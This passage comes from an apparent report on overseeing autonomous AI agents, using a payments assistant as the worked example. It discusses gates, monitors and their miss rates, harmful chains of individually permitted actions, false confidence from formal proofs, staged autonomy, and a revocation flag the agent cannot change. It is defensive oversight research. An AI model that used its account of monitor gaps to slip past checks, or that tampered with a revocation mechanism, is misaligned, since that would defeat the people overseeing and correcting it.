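An override also needs a safe fallback action. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop, whereas an aeroplane has to circle and a spacecraft has to enter a safe orbit. Refusing a payment is usually safe, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data in two incomplete pieces. The harness should therefore keep a copy that it can restore.

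### More autonomy means more exposure

When people no longer have to approve each step, they give agents more work, which creates more opportunities for harm. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. That figure may partly reflect which customers chose auto mode, but the product is also meant to increase how much work gets done.

If harmful proposals increase in proportion to the work, they rise from 40 to 50 a month, and the gate and monitor let through 2.8 harmful actions instead of 2.2. Volume would have to grow about 16-fold before the gate and monitor let through as many as the person did at the original volume. With the 17% miss rate, a tenfold increase would be enough, and companies that run agents day and night could easily reach that.

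As long as its premises hold, a sound gate blocks all the harms it covers, however much work the agent does, so the objection applies only to the harms it does not cover. For those, a constant miss rate produces more harm as work increases. A developer can limit the expected number of harmful actions per month instead of the miss rate, and add work only while the estimate stays below that limit. Larger tasks may also make each failure more serious, which a count does not capture.

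### Harm from permitted actions

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each pass the check. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar problem with two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The aircraft can be just outside that distance and still be approaching each other too fast to avoid breaking the rule.

Suppose the payments assistant may pay a supplier at most 500 dollars a day and must pay for every order on the day it confirms it. Confirming an order for 800 dollars breaks neither rule at that moment, but afterwards the assistant cannot obey both. The gate therefore has to act earlier. It should confirm an order only if

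paid today + confirmed but unpaid + new order ≤ 500.

Once someone has recognised a harmful combination and can define it from recorded actions, code can usually check for it. A gate with a complete record is better placed to do this than a person who sees one approval prompt at a time. The objection therefore applies at least as strongly to per-action approval as to gates.

Unforeseen combinations of actions are harder to guard against. Gekker and colleagues recommend assessing how an agent plans, chooses tools and changes its surroundings over long sequences of actions, instead of judging outputs one by one. A reviewer can do some of this afterwards by reading whole traces. That may be too late to prevent irreversible harm, so the developer should also limit how much the agent can do between reviews.

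### False confidence

A proof of one property can make people trust the whole agent. In the worked example, if a manager heard that the agent was "formally verified" and switched off the monitor as well as the approvals, the monthly total would rise from 2.2 to 20, even though the gate still worked perfectly.

Moon and Varshney warn that a verified containment layer is "not a complete safety solution". But even a careful reader may overestimate such a layer if part of its specification is vacuous, as it was in one of their tests.

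The risk that a guarantee creates false confidence is a good reason to describe it narrowly. For a payments assistant, a useful description would be: "No recipient gets more than 500 dollars in a day, provided that all payments go through this gate and its clock is right. This does not check whether the payee or the amount is correct." An organisation can also plant violations that the guarantee does not cover and see whether the monitor or an auditor catches them. The risk does not favour per-action approval, because a long log of approvals can also create false confidence.

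### Losing the skill to step in

Bainbridge's warning that automation leaves people out of practice also applies to agents. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, so a user may have to start judging commands just when the agent is in trouble and the user has lost track of its work.

Nobody has to step in to prevent harms that a gate covers, so losing the skill of intervening matters less there. The skill still matters for harms the gate does not cover and for when the gate fails. But clicking through prompts does not seem to preserve it either, since Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts.

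The transport precedents suggest two designs that are better than relying on a quick rescue by someone who has not practised. Pilots with Auto GCAS keep their skills because they still fly, and the automatic recovery uses a manoeuvre they already know from training. Line 14 does not need a driver who can take over immediately. An organisation that uses agents can likewise have people do some of the work themselves and hold regular drills on realistic failures, or it can design the agent to stop safely without help.

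### Extending autonomy in stages

A developer can reduce supervision in stages. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four. Agents first give advice, then work jointly with people, then carry out limited tasks under human review, and finally act with more freedom inside auditable limits. The paper argues that demonstrated reliability should determine when an agent moves to the next stage.

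*Soei* (2026) gives more definite conditions for coding agents. At its lowest level, L0, the agent only suggests code and a person applies every change. At L2 it edits without approval for each step, provided that every claim it makes about its work is verified or clearly flagged. The person then reviews only the flagged claims. At L4 it can merge and deploy code within a policy, with signed records of where each product came from and a log that others can replay. An agent earns a level separately for each class of task and drops back automatically if a measure gets worse, for example after a model upgrade. These levels are a proposal, and their thresholds would need testing in practice.

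If a proved gate covers the harm that a permission could cause, the developer needs to check the proof's premises, and a year without incidents adds little to the case for granting the permission. For other harms, the record matters, but a record from a lower stage may not apply to the next one. For example, an assistant that has only paid saved payees has not yet had the chance to choose a bad supplier. If a person approved each payment, the developer should also count the harmful proposals that the person rejected, since those would have gone through if no approval had been required.

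The payments assistant could advance like this:

| What the assistant may do alone | Conditions | Reasons to withdraw the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare payments for approval | The gate releases nothing without a recorded "yes" | A payment leaves without one |
| Pay saved payees, up to 500 dollars a day each and 1,000 in total | A proved gate, and a daily comparison of its log with the bank's statement | A payment is missing from the log, or the assistant gets a new way to pay |
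| Choose suppliers within a monthly budget | The same checks, plus a monitor with a measured miss rate and a monthly audit | The monitor misses too many planted violations, or the model changes before anyone repeats the test |

To support a claim that the monitor misses at most 5% of violations, the developer could plant 60 independent, representative violations and require the monitor to catch them all.

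Withdrawing an agent's authority needs as much care as expanding it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats authority as a reversible state that current evidence has to justify, rather than a reward for maturity. An agent may lose authority without doing anything wrong, because a security control has failed, conditions have changed beyond what the tests covered, or the organisation has become less willing to take risks.

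It should be easier to remove autonomy than to grant it. In the formal model of *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), an agent can gain autonomy only in a step that the whole team takes jointly, while a supervisor can withdraw it without anyone else's consent. However, the supervisor's own rule for accepting changes must allow the withdrawal, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Designers therefore have to prove that the rule always allows withdrawal or build a separate way to revoke permission. The payments assistant's revocation flag is one such way, as long as the harness reads the flag before every action and the agent cannot change it.

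Designers also have to decide how to restore autonomy. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which give control back as soon as the danger has passed, from *latched* ones, which also require a further condition, such as a person's decision. A latched design seems better for agents in most cases. For example, if a payment is missing from Monday's log, a person can find out where the money went before restoring the agent's autonomy, even if Tuesday's log is clean.

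When a problem appears, going back to having a person approve every action can make things worse. In the worked example, replacing the monitor with a person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions would raise the monthly total from 2.2 to about 17. It would be safer to keep the gate and the monitor running and reduce the assistant's permissions, for instance by limiting it to saved payees until someone finds the cause.
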